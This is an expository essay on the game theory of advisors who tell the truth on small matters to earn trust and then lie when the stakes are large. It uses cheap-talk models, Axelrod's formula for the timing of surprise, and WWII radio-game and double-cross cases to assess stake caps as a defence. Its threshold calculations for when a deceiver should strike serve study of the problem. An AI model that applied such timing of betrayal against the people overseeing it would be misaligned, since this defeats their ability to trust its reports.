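# Capping the stakes of advice from an advisor who may build trust in order to betray it

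## The problem: an advisor who is honest until a large decision comes up

People who act on advice usually know less than the advisor and cannot see the advisor's motives, though they can see how often the advisor has been right so far. An advisor who gains from the listener's mistakes can exploit this by telling the truth on small matters to earn belief, then lying when the stakes are large. Game theorists have studied this strategy for more than four decades. One defence is a stake cap, which limits how much may depend on any single piece of advice. The cap's value depends on when the deceiver chooses to lie under it and how much good advice the listener gives up because of it.

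In the Second World War, the German security services used the name "Red Orchestra" for Soviet spy networks in Western Europe, which reported to Moscow by radio. When the Germans caught the operators, they kept the transmitters running under their own control, a trick they called a *Funkspiel*, or radio game. As game theorists tell the story, the Germans at first sent accurate and even important reports, presumably so that Moscow would still trust the network at some key moment, such as a major offensive, when a false report would do the most damage. A waiter uses the same strategy with lower stakes when he steers a guest to a cheaper starter and later recommends the most expensive wine to the whole table.

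According to *The Rote Kapelle* (1979), the CIA's history of the Soviet spy networks, the Germans arrested Leopold Trepper, the Soviet chief in France, on 5 December 1942 and began transmitting in his name on 25 December. They hoped to catch more agents and to mislead Moscow about German plans on both fronts. To make the false reports believable, they had to send true ones as well, and these had to come from the army. Moscow's questions became more and more precise. In June 1943 the German command in the West objected to releasing further material because the questions now needed equally precise answers, "since otherwise the Moscow station will see through the Spiel".

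At least once, the Germans gave Moscow something valuable, a report on what they knew about British forces in the Mediterranean. They released it to keep up Moscow's confidence, and Moscow badly needed the information. Mostly they sent generalities, which was out of character for Trepper. They also carelessly sent one message, in whole or in part, four times between 22 March and 27 April 1943. The CIA presumes that Moscow knew of the deception from the start, though authorities disagree on whether Trepper had arranged this beforehand. The CIA also judges that Moscow profited from the traffic much more than Berlin did.

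The deceiver gives up something of value with each true report and hopes to recover more than that later. A stake cap limits how much it can recover.

### The one-period advice game

A small game can model this. The state of the world, s, is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The advisor sees the state and sends a message, m, which is also 0 or 1. The listener sees only the message and picks an action, a, anywhere between 0 and 1, trying to match the state. The listener earns 1 − (a − s)², multiplied by the stakes of the decision. An honest advisor always reports the true state. A deceiver earns (a − s)² times the stakes, so its payoff and the listener's always add up to the stakes.

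Without advice, the listener's best action is a = 1/2. The error is 1/2 in either state, so the squared error is 1/4 and the listener earns 3/4 per unit of stakes. Fully believing a message earns 1 per unit if it is true and 0 if it is false, which is 1/4 more or 3/4 less than acting without advice. A listener who had to either believe the message fully or ignore it should believe it only if the chance of a lie is below one in four.

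The listener can also partly believe the message. Distrust, d, is the distance between the message and the action. It is 0 when the listener fully trusts the message and 1/2 when the listener ignores it. If the message is false with probability q, and q is no more than 1/2, the listener's best choice is d = q. The model uses squared error because it makes the best action equal to the listener's honest estimate. The expected payoff is then 1 − q(1 − q) per unit of stakes. This is 0.91 at q = 0.1 and falls back to 3/4 at q = 1/2, where the advice is worth nothing because the listener does equally well by ignoring it.

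### Why the talk is cheap

The advisor's message, whether true or false, affects these payoffs only through what the listener does next. Economists call such messages cheap talk, which Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, defined as communication that is costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable. In the advice game, the message is nonverifiable only until the listener has acted, because the truth comes out afterwards.

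Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue in *Cheap Talk* that cheap talk, which has no direct effect on payoffs, can still be worth something, because people respond to it and their responses affect payoffs. They imagine a worker, Sally, who knows her own ability, and an employer who must give her either a demanding job or an undemanding one. If Sally would be unhappy in a job that didn't match her ability, she has no reason to lie and the employer can believe her. If she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, she will always claim high ability, so the employer learns nothing from the claim.

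Many real advisors fall somewhere between these two Sallys. In the standard model of such advisors, from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the advisor reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in. Farrell and Rabin explain that such vague advice can survive because the only exaggerations available are too large to tempt the advisor. The further apart the two parties' wishes are, the vaguer the advice has to be.

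In that model the listener knows how far the advisor's wishes differ from their own. Here the listener does not know whether the two sides' wishes differ at all, but if they do, they are directly opposed. Wolitzky (2024) states in *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT course slides on cheap talk, that when wishes are directly opposed, every equilibrium gives each side the same payoff as "babbling", in which the messages are unrelated to the truth and the listener ignores them. A listener who knew the advisor was a deceiver would choose 1/2 and collect 3/4, so the advice has value only because the advisor may be honest.

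Let credibility, c, be the chance that the advisor is honest, and suppose there is only one decision. A deceiver prefers lying to telling the truth as long as d is below 1/2. If c is above 1/2, the deceiver always lies, so the message is false with probability 1 − c, and the listener sets d to 1 − c. If c is 1/2 or less, the deceiver lies just often enough to make the message equally likely to be true or false. If one advisor in five is honest, a single piece of advice from a stranger is therefore worthless to the listener, and the deceiver gets 1/4, the same as if the listener had received no advice. To do better, the deceiver must first raise credibility above 1/2, which requires a track record.

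### What a clean record proves

Suppose that 20% of advisors are honest and the rest are deceivers who lie at random half the time. The odds that an advisor is honest start at 1 to 4. An honest advisor is twice as likely as a deceiver to send a true message, so by Bayes' rule each true message doubles the odds. After four true messages, the odds are 16 to 4. The advisor's credibility, meaning the probability that it is honest, has risen from 0.2 to 0.33, 0.5, 0.67 and finally 0.8. A single lie at any point would have reduced it to zero, since honest advisors never lie.

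Suppose instead that every deceiver tells the truth in all the small periods and waits to lie until the key period, the one decision whose stakes are far above the rest. A true message in a small period is then as likely from a deceiver as from an honest advisor, so credibility stays at 0.2 no matter how many truths the advisor tells. More generally, if deceivers tell the truth with probability t in each small period, n truths multiply the odds that the advisor is honest by 1/tⁿ. With t = 0.9, four truths raise credibility only to about 0.28.

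The same spotless record can thus justify a credibility of 0.8 or 0.2, depending on how the listener assumes deceivers behave when little is at stake. More true statements about small matters will not settle which value is right. Farrell and Rabin observe that people start from the literal meaning of what they hear and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. That is the right question here too, but an honest advisor and a patient deceiver both have good reason to tell the truth about a trivial matter.

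A wrong assumption about when deceivers lie can greatly reduce the listener's earnings. A listener who expects random liars will put the chance of a lie in the fifth period at 0.2 × 1/2, or 0.1, and set d = 0.1. If every deceiver has been waiting for that period, the true chance is 0.8. The listener then earns 0.35 per unit of stakes on average, less than half of what they would have earned by ignoring the advisor. Many subjects made this sort of mistake in a twenty-period laboratory version of the game. A listener who knew the deceiver's plan would do the opposite of what the message recommended, but then the deceiver would do better to tell the truth. Neither side can therefore settle on a fixed plan that the other can foresee. Joel Sobel analyzed this contest in a 1985 model.

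### Three forms of cap

A stake cap is a limit the listener sets on how much any single decision based on advice can gain or lose. A patient deceiver can usually lower the listener's distrust by giving honest advice for long enough, but this doesn't raise the cap.

A listener can cap the stakes by refusing advice on any matter above a set limit and deciding alone. The listener can also apply the advice to only part of what is at stake. For example, an investor with ten million to place can put two million where the advisor says and handle the rest as if no advice had been given. Or the listener can split a large decision into small ones and wait for the outcome of each before making the next.

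Suppose a decision has stakes of 10 and the cap is 2. The listener fully believes the advisor until the first lie, then ignores the advisor. Splitting the decision gives five pieces with stakes of 2 each, and each piece depends on a separate fact.

| What the listener does | Payoff if the advisor is truthful throughout | Payoff if the advisor lies at the first chance |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 10 | 0 |
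| Refuses advice | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Acts with 2 of the 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Splits into five pieces | 10 | 6 |

Splitting looks like by far the best of these options. It keeps the whole value of an honest advisor and loses no more to a deceiver than partial exposure does. Splitting does even better if a single fact governs all five pieces, because the first outcome reveals that fact and the listener no longer needs the advisor. The pieces need not be equal. *Starting Small* reports on experiments with a twice-played prisoners' dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. It argues for raising the stakes in the second round, but not by too much.

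Splitting has the most demanding requirements. The decision must be divisible, the listener must have time, and each outcome must arrive before the next piece is due. Many large decisions don't meet these conditions. A patient, for example, either has an operation or doesn't. When a decision is indivisible, the listener can't split it, and partial exposure is possible only if they can offset some of the risk elsewhere, for instance by buying insurance. The listener can always refuse, but how much they lose by refusing depends on how well they can decide alone. This is set at a fairly comfortable 3/4 in the game and may be far worse in life.

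Caps, and refusal above all, are also hard to keep in place. When the large decision arrives, a listener who trusts their own estimate of q will want to drop the cap, because the payoff from acting on the message with the right amount of distrust, 1 − q(1 − q), is never below the 3/4 that comes from ignoring it. Keeping the cap therefore takes commitment, which the listener lacks in ordinary cheap talk. Wolitzky points out that the listener cannot bind themselves to a decision rule in advance, and that arrangements which allow this, such as delegating the decision, make more outcomes possible. In this game, refusal can help only by protecting a listener whose estimate is wrong, or by changing when and how often the deceiver lies.

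### What the game takes for granted

The Bayes calculation assumed that the listener finds out after every period whether the message was true. If lies stay hidden, a clean record is even weaker evidence of honesty than in that calculation, and splitting a decision into pieces no longer helps, because the listener learns nothing between pieces.

Both sides can also see the stakes. A deceiver who cannot tell which period is key cannot save the lie for it. The listener is worse off if only the deceiver knows which question is important, because the listener will think it small enough to fall under the cap and accept the advice. A spy service running a captured radio is in roughly that deceiver's position, since it knows its own army's plans and the people at the other end do not.

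Finally, there is only one advisor. The entry *Cheap Talk* in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics* lists ways to get better information than one biased expert will give, including longer communication, contracts and asking additional experts. Wolitzky describes how two advisors might keep each other truthful: the listener believes them when they agree, and when they disagree takes an action that both of them dislike. That threat doesn't work against the deceiver described here, who loses only when the listener gains. A second advisor can still serve as a check if the deceiver does not control both. Moscow had such a check in its network in Switzerland, which was getting high-level information out of Berlin almost as soon as the German commands received it. Moscow also had a second agent under German control, Victor Sukolov, supposedly at work in Marseilles while Trepper was in Paris.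 The CIA found that on 30 July 1943 the Germans sent Moscow the same message, word for word, from both agents.

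## 1979: when a deceiver should strike, and how a cap changes the timing

The Germans who ran the captured Soviet radios had to decide when to stop sending the truth. Lying too early would waste the channel on something minor, but if they waited too long, Moscow might discover the deception first. Axelrod (1979), in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, treated this as one case of a general problem. Double agents, cracked codes and new weapons can all surprise an enemy, but using one usually risks revealing it. Its owner has to choose between using it now and saving it for a more important event that may never come.

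The British had the same problem with the German spies they caught and turned. Masterman spent more than four years in this work and described it in a 1945 report, later published as *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945* (1972). When asked to pass false information, the British refused to send anything that they thought the Germans would disbelieve or that would certainly "blow" the agent. Otherwise, he explains, they might have had no agents left when the invasion of France came.

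Axelrod illustrates the choice with a die that sets the stakes. A player who always strikes at the first roll wins $7 on average. Waiting for a three or more raises the average to $8.25, the best available, but holding out for a six loses $3 on average. These averages fit a game in which striking pays twice the number rolled, in dollars, and ends play, while each roll the player lets pass costs the number rolled. Axelrod also proves that in his type of model the best plan is always to wait until the stakes reach a certain level and then strike.

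### The threshold formula

Axelrod returned to the model 35 years later with Rumen Iliev. In 2014 Axelrod and Iliev, in *Timing of cyber conflict*, applied it to attackers who know of a flaw in a target's computers. The attacker knows the current stakes, s, and how often each level of stakes comes up, but not when the next large event will arrive. Four quantities then decide the timing:

- Stealth, S, is the probability that the resource still works next period if its owner uses it now. For a deceiving advisor, it is the chance that the listener still believes the advisor after a lie.
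- Persistence, P, is the probability that the resource still works next period if its owner leaves it alone. For the advisor, it is the chance of still being believed after telling the truth.
- The discount factor, w, is what a payoff of 1 in the next period is worth today. They use 0.9.
- The threshold, T, is the lowest level of stakes at which the owner strikes.

Let G(T) be the average stakes of the events that reach the threshold, and V the value of the resource to its owner. When the stakes reach T, the owner collects G(T) on average and keeps the resource with probability S. When they fall short, the owner collects nothing and keeps it with probability P. So

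V = Pr(s ≥ T) · [G(T) + wSV] + [1 − Pr(s ≥ T)] · wPV

and collecting the terms in V gives

V = Pr(s ≥ T) · G(T) / [(1 − wP) + Pr(s ≥ T) · w(P − S)].

Suppose a fair die sets the stakes, P is 1 and S is 0.5. An owner who strikes on a four or more does so half the time, at average stakes of 5, so the numerator is 0.5 × 5, or 2.5. The denominator is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.325. The resource is therefore worth 7.69, as Axelrod and Iliev report. Its value would fall to 7.50 with a threshold of three and to 7.33 with a threshold of five.

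A quicker way to find the threshold is to compare the value of striking now, s + wSV, with the value of waiting, wPV. The owner should strike whenever s is at least w(P − S)V. In the example this is 0.9 × 0.5 × 7.69, or about 3.5, so a four is enough.

This condition also shows why the two kinds of durability have opposite effects. High Persistence raises the threshold because it makes waiting safe, while high Stealth lowers it because the owner can probably strike again. In Axelrod and Iliev's figures, with Persistence at 0.8, raising Stealth from 0.1 to 0.8 lowers the best threshold from three to one. Rare, very large stakes also raise the threshold, because they make the resource worth much more than a typical event. If the faces of the die pay 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the owner in the example should strike on the top two faces instead of the top three.

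When the stakes never vary, the best policy is to strike at once and keep striking for as long as the resource lasts. Waiting delays the same gain and risks losing it. Axelrod and Iliev give the example of criminals with stolen credit card details, for whom the stakes are about the same every day.

Axelrod notes that if the yearly risk of discovery is constant, the risk per event is higher in peacetime, when events are far apart. So if two advisors can each expect to be found out within a few years, the one the listener consults once a year has less reason to wait for a big question than the one who answers every day.

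Axelrod and Iliev warn targets against judging their vulnerability by what happens when the stakes are low or moderate. An attacker may have done nothing so far only because the stakes have not reached the threshold for attacking.

### Do real deceivers behave like this?

The 2014 paper applies the model to four cases. One is Stuxnet, the computer worm that temporarily disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant. It relied on four previously unknown software flaws. Its makers had to expect that someone might soon fix one of these flaws, so its Persistence was low. They had also hidden it well, and it escaped detection for 17 months. Low Persistence, good Stealth and high stakes all favour early use, and Stuxnet apparently was used early.

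In 2010, China supplied 97% of the world's rare-earth exports, and it halted them during a dispute over a fishing captain whom Japan had detained. Japan released the captain within three days. Japan, the United States and others then invested in production elsewhere, so the same threat would not work again. Axelrod and Iliev conclude that China should have waited for a dispute with higher stakes.

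This may be good advice, but the cases are a weak test of the model. When an actor strikes early for modest stakes, as Chinese military hackers did for years, low Persistence or high Stealth can explain it, and Axelrod and Iliev offer both explanations. If neither fits, the strike can be called a mistake. The formula is therefore better for advising a deceiver than for predicting what one will do.

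The Normandy landings show that a deceiver can badly misjudge Stealth. On 9 June 1944, three days after the landings began, the double agent the British called Garbo reported that the landings were a diversion and that the main assault would fall on the Pas de Calais. According to Masterman, about seven German divisions that might have gone to Normandy stayed near Calais for two weeks. The British had always assumed that this deception would expose all their agents. In the model's terms, they had estimated S as close to zero and saved the agents for the largest stakes of the war.

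In fact the Germans went on believing. They seem to have concluded that the Allies had really planned the Calais attack and dropped it because Normandy went so well. In March 1945 they even asked another agent, Bronx, to warn them of the next landing with much the same telegram code she had used to mislead them in May 1944. Smaller lies did sometimes damage an agent's credibility, though. Masterman says that two agents called Mutt and Jeff always had a slightly doubtful reputation because they had repeatedly helped to threaten invasions of Norway.

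Nothing ever proved Garbo's lie false, because a plan that someone says was cancelled looks the same afterwards as a plan that never existed. A cap still limits the damage from each lie of this kind, but the listener can't count on finding out that the advisor lied.

### What a cap does to the timing

Axelrod mentioned something like a stake cap in a footnote. He observed that the parties to a treaty can sometimes keep the stakes fairly uniform from one stage to the next, as in a gradual withdrawal of troops, so that neither side ever reaches a point where it would gain from a surprise breach.

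This differs from the 2014 result, in which constant stakes lead to an immediate strike, because what the deceiver gets from behaving well differs between the two cases. A state that benefits from a treaty has something to lose by breaking it, so it may never do so if no single stage offers a large enough prize. The attacker in the formula, like the deceiver in the advice game, gets nothing from restraint except a later chance to attack, so constant stakes only make it strike sooner.

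Neither paper calculates how a cap would affect such an advisor, so the figures below are new calculations using their formula. In these calculations, one lie permanently exposes the advisor (S = 0), telling the truth never does (P = 1), and the discount factor is 0.9. Each period the stakes are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 with equal probability, and the listener believes everything until the first lie. The cap works by partial exposure, so under a cap of 8, a decision with stakes of 32 puts only 8 at risk.

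| Cap | Deceiver's value | Chance of a lie in each period before exposure | Mean stakes advised on |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3 | 1/6 | 10.5 |
| 16 | 13.3 | 1/3 | 7.8 |
| 8 | 7.3 | 1/2 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 3.8 | 2/3 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 5/6 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |

Without a cap, the deceiver waits for a decision with stakes of 32 before lying. With a cap of 8, decisions of 8, 16 and 32 all offer the deceiver the same gain, so the deceiver lies on the first one that comes along. The listener then loses 8 instead of 32, and the lie exposes the deceiver after two periods on average instead of six. With a cap of 1, the deceiver lies immediately, and the listener finds them out after one trivial mistake.

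The drawback of a cap is that the listener no longer uses some of the advice. A cap of 16 removes about a quarter of the stakes advised on, a cap of 8 about half, and a cap of 1 more than nine tenths. The first cut, from no cap to 16, reduces the deceiver's value the most for each unit of mean stakes lost. It lowers the deceiver's value by 8 and the mean stakes by 2.7, whereas going from 2 to 1 lowers the deceiver's value by only 1 and the mean stakes by 0.8.

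Refusing advice on large matters works less well here than partial exposure. Suppose the listener takes advice on everything up to 16 and decides alone when a 32 comes up. The mean stakes advised on are 5.2, the same as with a partial-exposure cap of 8. But the deceiver now waits for a 16, which comes up only one period in six, so the listener faces a bigger lie and waits three times as long for it. The resource is worth 10.7 instead of 7.3.

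### Counting the cost of telling the truth

In the table, the deceiver loses only time by waiting. In the advice game, it also loses 1/4 per unit of stakes on each believed truth, compared with the 3/4 it gains from a believed lie. This loss makes it less patient. With the same stakes and no cap, it lies when the stakes are 16 or 32, so the chance of a lie is already 1/3 per period. A cap of 16 raises that chance to 1/2, and lowering the cap to 8 leaves it there. A tighter cap therefore always reduces the deceiver's prize, but it doesn't always make the lie come sooner.

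These payoffs also allow a rough test of whether the cap is worth having. Over the whole future, discounted at 0.9, the listener gains 26.3 from an honest advisor without a cap and 7.9 with a cap of 4. The listener loses 13.4 to a deceiver without a cap and 2.7 with it.

If half of all advisors are honest, the listener does best with no cap, gaining 6.4 on average against 5.5 with a cap of 16. If only three in ten are honest, the listener loses 1.5 on average without a cap but gains 0.5 with a cap of 4. If two in ten are honest, the listener loses money under every cap in the table and should ignore the advisor. A cap helps this listener only when the advisor's initial credibility is between about 0.23 and 0.42. This range is fairly narrow, and a listener who knows so little about the advisor will have trouble telling whether they are in it.

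### The victim who never suspects anything

A serious objection to all of these figures is that they assume the listener believes the advisor completely until the first lie, even when a 32 comes up and a deceiver would obviously want to use it. A listener who had seen the table would be most suspicious then. The 32 would therefore be worth less to the deceiver, who might prefer to lie about an 8 that the listener wasn't worried about. Axelrod and Iliev leave a fuller treatment of how the two sides interact to future research, although in 1985 Sobel had already modelled listeners who anticipate betrayal.

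Still, blind trust is not an absurd assumption. Axelrod argued that leaders may be overconfident in predicting their opponents just when the stakes get large, and the German command in 1944 fits that description rather well. But a theory of caps shouldn't depend on the listener being foolish.

Later work on spies drops the assumption. *Le Bureau des Légendes* (Galiani and Mettola La Giglia, 2026) models a double agent whom two rival agencies both coerce. The agent lasts only while both agencies' beliefs stay within a "corridor of survival", in which each still wants to continue. Collapse is inevitable, partly because an agency learns about the agent from the agent's work. How long it takes depends on how well the agencies monitor, how severely they punish and what protection costs, so the deceiver cannot rely on a fixed persistence. A listener who learns something from quiet periods gives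 the deceiver a reason to strike earlier, even without a cap.

*Intelligence Breakthroughs* (Bils, Judd and Smith, 2024) models a spy who may or may not be able to observe a target's moves. The target wants to act on what it knows, but it sometimes disguises its moves in case the spy is watching, even though this lowers its payoff. A spy who can't observe them always plays safe, so a bold move reveals that the spy is watching. Each period without one makes the target less suspicious and less inclined to disguise its moves.

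Suppose a disguise lowers the target's payoff by 0.2, the spy's best-aimed move lowers it by 1, and both sides discount the future at 0.9. Under their equations, if the target thinks there is a 30% chance that the spy is watching, it acts openly about 96% of the time. A watching spy strikes with probability 0.72 and otherwise pretends to see nothing. If the period passes quietly, the target's suspicion falls to about 11%. The target then drops all disguise, and a watching spy strikes for certain.

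In Bils and colleagues' model, the stakes are the same in every period. Under the 2014 formula, the spy would then strike immediately, but here the spy sometimes waits because a strike gains more when the target is more trusting. A stake cap can therefore remove a deceiver's reason to wait for a bigger decision, but the deceiver may still wait because the listener's trust grows with every quiet period.

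## 1985 to 1992: listeners who expect to be betrayed

Calculations in Axelrod's tradition assume a victim who believes everything until the first lie. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, dropped that assumption. His listener knows from the start that the advisor may be an enemy and decides how far to believe each message by working out what an enemy would do.

### The friend and the enemy

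Sobel's advisor is either a friend, whose interests match the listener's, or an enemy, whose interests are opposed. The friend corresponds to the honest advisor in the advice game, and the enemy to the deceiver. Sobel assumes that the friend always tells the truth. The listener starts with a belief about which kind of advisor this is, acts on the message, learns whether it was true, and revises the belief.

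An enemy can deceive the listener only once, because the first lie exposes the enemy and the listener ignores all further messages. From then on, both sides get what they would have got without advice.

Sobel writes that people become credible by consistently providing accurate and valuable information. The information must be valuable because enemies have little reason to lie about something worthless. At some stage, an enemy benefits from lying to "cash in" on the resulting reputation.

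In the advice game, the deceiver weighs the gain from lying now against the value of keeping a clean record. A lie earns it (1 − 2d) more per unit of stakes than the truth would, where d is the listener's distrust. A clean record is worth whatever the deceiver can still earn in later periods beyond the 1/4 per unit that an exposed deceiver gets. The deceiver lies if the first amount is larger and tells the truth if the second is larger. If they are equal, it is indifferent, so it can choose at random.

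### Why deceivers cannot all wait

Suppose again that 20% of advisors are honest and that every deceiver plans to wait for the key period. A listener who understands the plan believes all the early messages completely. But credibility is still 0.2 when the key period arrives, so the deceiver gets only 1/4 per unit of stakes, the same as if it had already been exposed. A deceiver would do better by lying earlier, while the listener fully believes it, so deceivers would not all follow the plan.

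Raising the stakes of the key period doesn't make the plan work, because the deceiver gains nothing from a listener who expects the betrayal, however high the stakes. For all deceivers to wait to betray, credibility must start above 1/2. They can all wait, for example, if nine advisors in ten are honest and the last decision is ten times as large as the one before it.

When credibility starts lower, some deceivers have to lie early. Each early lie removes a deceiver from the pool of advisors with clean records, which makes the rest more believable. With 20% honest advisors, more than three quarters of the deceivers must expose themselves before a message in the key period is useful to the listener. The deceivers don't need to agree on who lies first, because each can choose at random when to lie. The listener then faces some chance of a first lie in many different periods.

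A case with three decisions of equal stakes shows how this works. Half of all advisors are honest, and nobody discounts the future. For a deceiver to be willing to wait, the gain from lying now must equal the value of a clean record at the next decision:

1 − 2d(now) = (1 − d(next))² − 1/4.

Every deceiver lies at least once, so only the honest advisors, half of the total, tell the truth at all three decisions. The chances of a true message at the three decisions must therefore multiply to 0.5. These conditions give the following figures for an advisor with a clean record.

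| Decision | Credibility beforehand | Chance that a remaining deceiver lies | Chance that the message is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Second | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| Third | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

About 62% of deceivers lie at the first decision, 29% at the second and 9% at the third. The listener distrusts the first message most. At the third decision, every deceiver who has not yet lied does so, but so few are left that believing the message is quite safe.

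If the stakes differ, each side of the equation must be multiplied by the stakes of its own decision. When the next decision is much larger than the present one and the advisor's record will still matter, the right side can exceed anything a lie could gain today, so every deceiver tells the truth. Credibility rises only after decisions large enough to have tempted some deceivers to lie. Sobel's paper also contains a loan model, which *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) lists among the models in which stakes start small and grow.

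A deceiver may also behave well because it likes the job. Salonen and Wiberg (1987), in *Reputation Pays*, describe a board that fills a post for five terms, one term at a time. One candidate is safe and worth 0.5 to the board per term. The other is worth 1 if he follows the board's preferred policy and 0 if he follows the opposite one, and the board sees a one in three chance that he shares its preference. For a single term, the board would choose the safe candidate. Over five terms, it can appoint the risky candidate to the first four. Even if he dislikes the board's policy, he follows it for three terms, follows it with probability 1/2 in the fourth, and does as he likes in the fifth if the board appoints him again.

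The stakes are the same in every term, yet the candidate waits before defying the board, whereas a deceiver in the three-decision example usually lies at once. The candidate waits because he earns 2 for holding the post and following the board's policy, and only 1 more for defying it. The deceiver in the advice game gets no such reward for cooperating. The treaty partner in Axelrod's footnote is like the candidate, since he gains from the treaty while it lasts.

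### When a lie can pass for a mistake

In Sobel's model an honest advisor is never wrong. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Bénabou and Laroque, 1992) extended the model to advisors whose own information is unreliable. In its financial market, people with private information make announcements that affect prices. When an announcement proves false, the public can't tell whether the insider lied or was mistaken. An opportunistic insider can therefore manipulate prices repeatedly, "without ever being fully found out".

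Suppose an honest advisor is wrong one time in ten. A deceiver has equally good information but reverses it in one message out of five, so 26% of its messages are false. A listener who gives the advisor a credibility of 0.8 and then sees a false message should lower it to about 0.61. Five true messages in a row bring it back to 0.8, and the deceiver can lie again. Because honest advisors also make mistakes, the deceiver can lie without being exposed, which Axelrod and Iliev call Stealth.

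Any cap that relies on exposure after one lie is weaker when advisors can be mistaken, because the listener then has to decide how many false messages to tolerate. If advisors always know the truth, a deceiver can cause at most one capped loss. A listener who dismisses fallible advisors at the first false message will lose 88% of the honest ones within twenty decisions. Waiting for the fifth false message reduces that to about 4%, but it also lets a deceiver mislead the listener five times, and the listener can lose the full amount of the cap each time. The listener therefore needs a limit on total losses as well as on each decision.

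The pattern of errors can help a listener tell an honest advisor from a deceiver. If large questions are no harder than small ones, an honest advisor should be wrong equally often on both, while a deceiver's false messages should cluster where the stakes are high. A listener who tracks the advisor's accuracy on large decisions separately may notice this, but large decisions are rare, so the evidence may take years to build up.

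### The threat to stop listening

Sobel's listener permanently ignores an advisor who is exposed as an enemy. That is easy when the advisor is a pure enemy, but most biased advisors still know things the listener needs. In *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, Kivinen and Kuzmics (2026) consider a minister who depends on a long-serving official, as in the television comedy *Yes Minister*. The minister can't fire the official, and nobody else has the information. Both know that their wishes partly conflict. They face new questions indefinitely, and the truth about each one comes out afterwards.

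The minister's obvious strategy follows the saying "fool me once, shame on you". The official tells the truth, and if the minister ever catches him lying, the minister ignores everything he says from then on. In standard theory, this threat can keep a sufficiently patient official honest. But once the minister carries it out, both are worse off than before the lie, so they have every reason to agree to start again. An official who foresees this has much less to fear from lying. Kivinen and Kuzmics compare this to a parent who threatens never to believe a child again but doesn't really want to go through with it.

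They therefore look for arrangements in which the two sides never reach a point where both would rather go back to another part of the same plan. Their main theorem is that under any such arrangement, the listener's payoff is below the best possible payoff by a definite margin. The listener has to make some concessions to keep the advice truthful. In the simplest example, with two states and two actions, the advisor reports truthfully and the listener sometimes takes the action the advisor wants instead of the one that fits the facts. After a lie, the listener keeps listening but sometimes chooses the action the advisor likes least.

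How much the listener loses depends on how far the two sides' wishes differ. In a version based on Crawford and Sobel's model, a more biased advisor leaves the listener worse off, although advice from even an extremely biased one is better than getting no advice. The proofs assume that each side can observe the other's whole strategy after every round. Kivinen and Kuzmics show that the main theorem also holds when the two sides observe only the state, the message and the action.

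The theorem does not undermine Sobel's threat against a pure enemy. In the advice game, the deceiver would lose whatever the listener gained from a fresh start, so they have nothing to renegotiate. The threat is much weaker against a salesperson or an official. A stake cap is also much weaker against them, because both sides may want to lift it when a large decision arrives.

### Good advisors who hold back

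*Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) questions the assumption that a well-meaning advisor tells the truth. It considers bad advisors who always push in the same direction, such as brokers who want their clients to buy a stock so that they can sell their own surplus. Bad brokers recommend the stock more often than good ones do, so a recommendation to buy lowers a broker's reputation even if the price then rises. A good broker who wants the client to listen to her later may therefore withhold a sound recommendation to buy. If she cares enough about the future, the client learns nothing from her.

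An earlier version, Morris (1997), lets the importance of each decision vary at random. For a fixed value of reputation, a good advisor can be truthful when the current decision is important enough. If the decision is unimportant enough, the advice conveys no information in any equilibrium.

This could make a cap counterproductive. If a client tests a new broker on trivial sums and has much larger ones waiting, the broker has a valuable reputation to protect and little reason to risk it on the trivial sums. A permanent cap on the large sums would reduce that problem by making future reputation less valuable. The problem also depends on the bad advisor's bias having a known direction. Morris finds that when the bad advisor has no particular bias, like the deceiver in the advice game, telling the truth improves a good advisor's reputation.

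### The case against any cap

A listener who knows q, the chance that the message is false, doesn't seem to need a cap. With the right amount of distrust, advice is never worse than no advice, and the gain per unit of stakes is

1/4 − q(1 − q) = (1/2 − q)².

This gain is proportional to the stakes. At q = 0.3, advice on a decision with stakes of 32 is worth 1.28. Putting only 8 of the 32 at risk reduces this to 0.32 and has no benefit. A Bayesian listener should trust a suspicious message less, without reducing the stakes.

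The usual reply is that q isn't fixed, because a deceiver who knows about the cap in advance will lie at different times, and this may leave the listener better off. Gryglewicz and Kolb (2022) study a related effect in a model where the stakes of keeping a reputation change over time, and an agent is tempted to give up its reputation when the stakes fall low enough. By the same logic, capping the stakes of future decisions gives a deceiver less reason to protect its record.

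This reply fails in the advice game, though. The honest advisor's behaviour is fixed and the deceiver gains exactly what the listener loses, so the deceiver is in effect trying to minimise the listener's average payoff. In such games, von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that the listener does as well in equilibrium as under the best plan they could announce beforehand. A cap is one plan they could announce. Acting on 2 of the 10 at stake, for instance, has the same average result as acting on all 10 one time in five. The cap will change the timing of the deceiver's lies, but a fully Bayesian listener can't benefit from that change.

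A listener can end up worse off by capping the stakes of the advice they accept. In the three-decision example, the listener gains a total of 0.19 compared with having no advice. If they announce that they will refuse advice on the third decision, the total falls to 0.07. They lose the value of the third message, and the first two become less reliable because the deceiver now has less to gain from a clean record.

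The reply works better when the deceiver's gain differs from the listener's loss, because the minimax argument then no longer applies. For example, a corrupt broker's commission may be tiny compared with what the client loses. It may then also be possible to limit the advisor's gain without limiting how the listener uses the advice. Bénabou and Laroque conclude that restrictions on trading by insiders may be needed when the public can't easily check whether insiders are truthful. These restrictions directly reduce an insider's reward for a false announcement.

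### Listeners who get the probability wrong

The case against caps also assumes that the listener knows q. Suppose the listener believes the chance of a lie is e and sets d = e. The average gain over having no advice is then

(1/2 − q)² − (e − q)²

per unit of stakes. The advice does harm whenever the listener's estimate is further from the truth than the truth is from 1/2. The listener who expected random liars and met patient ones put the chance at 0.1 when it was 0.8. On a decision with stakes of 32, that mistake costs 12.8, or 3.2 if only 8 is at risk.

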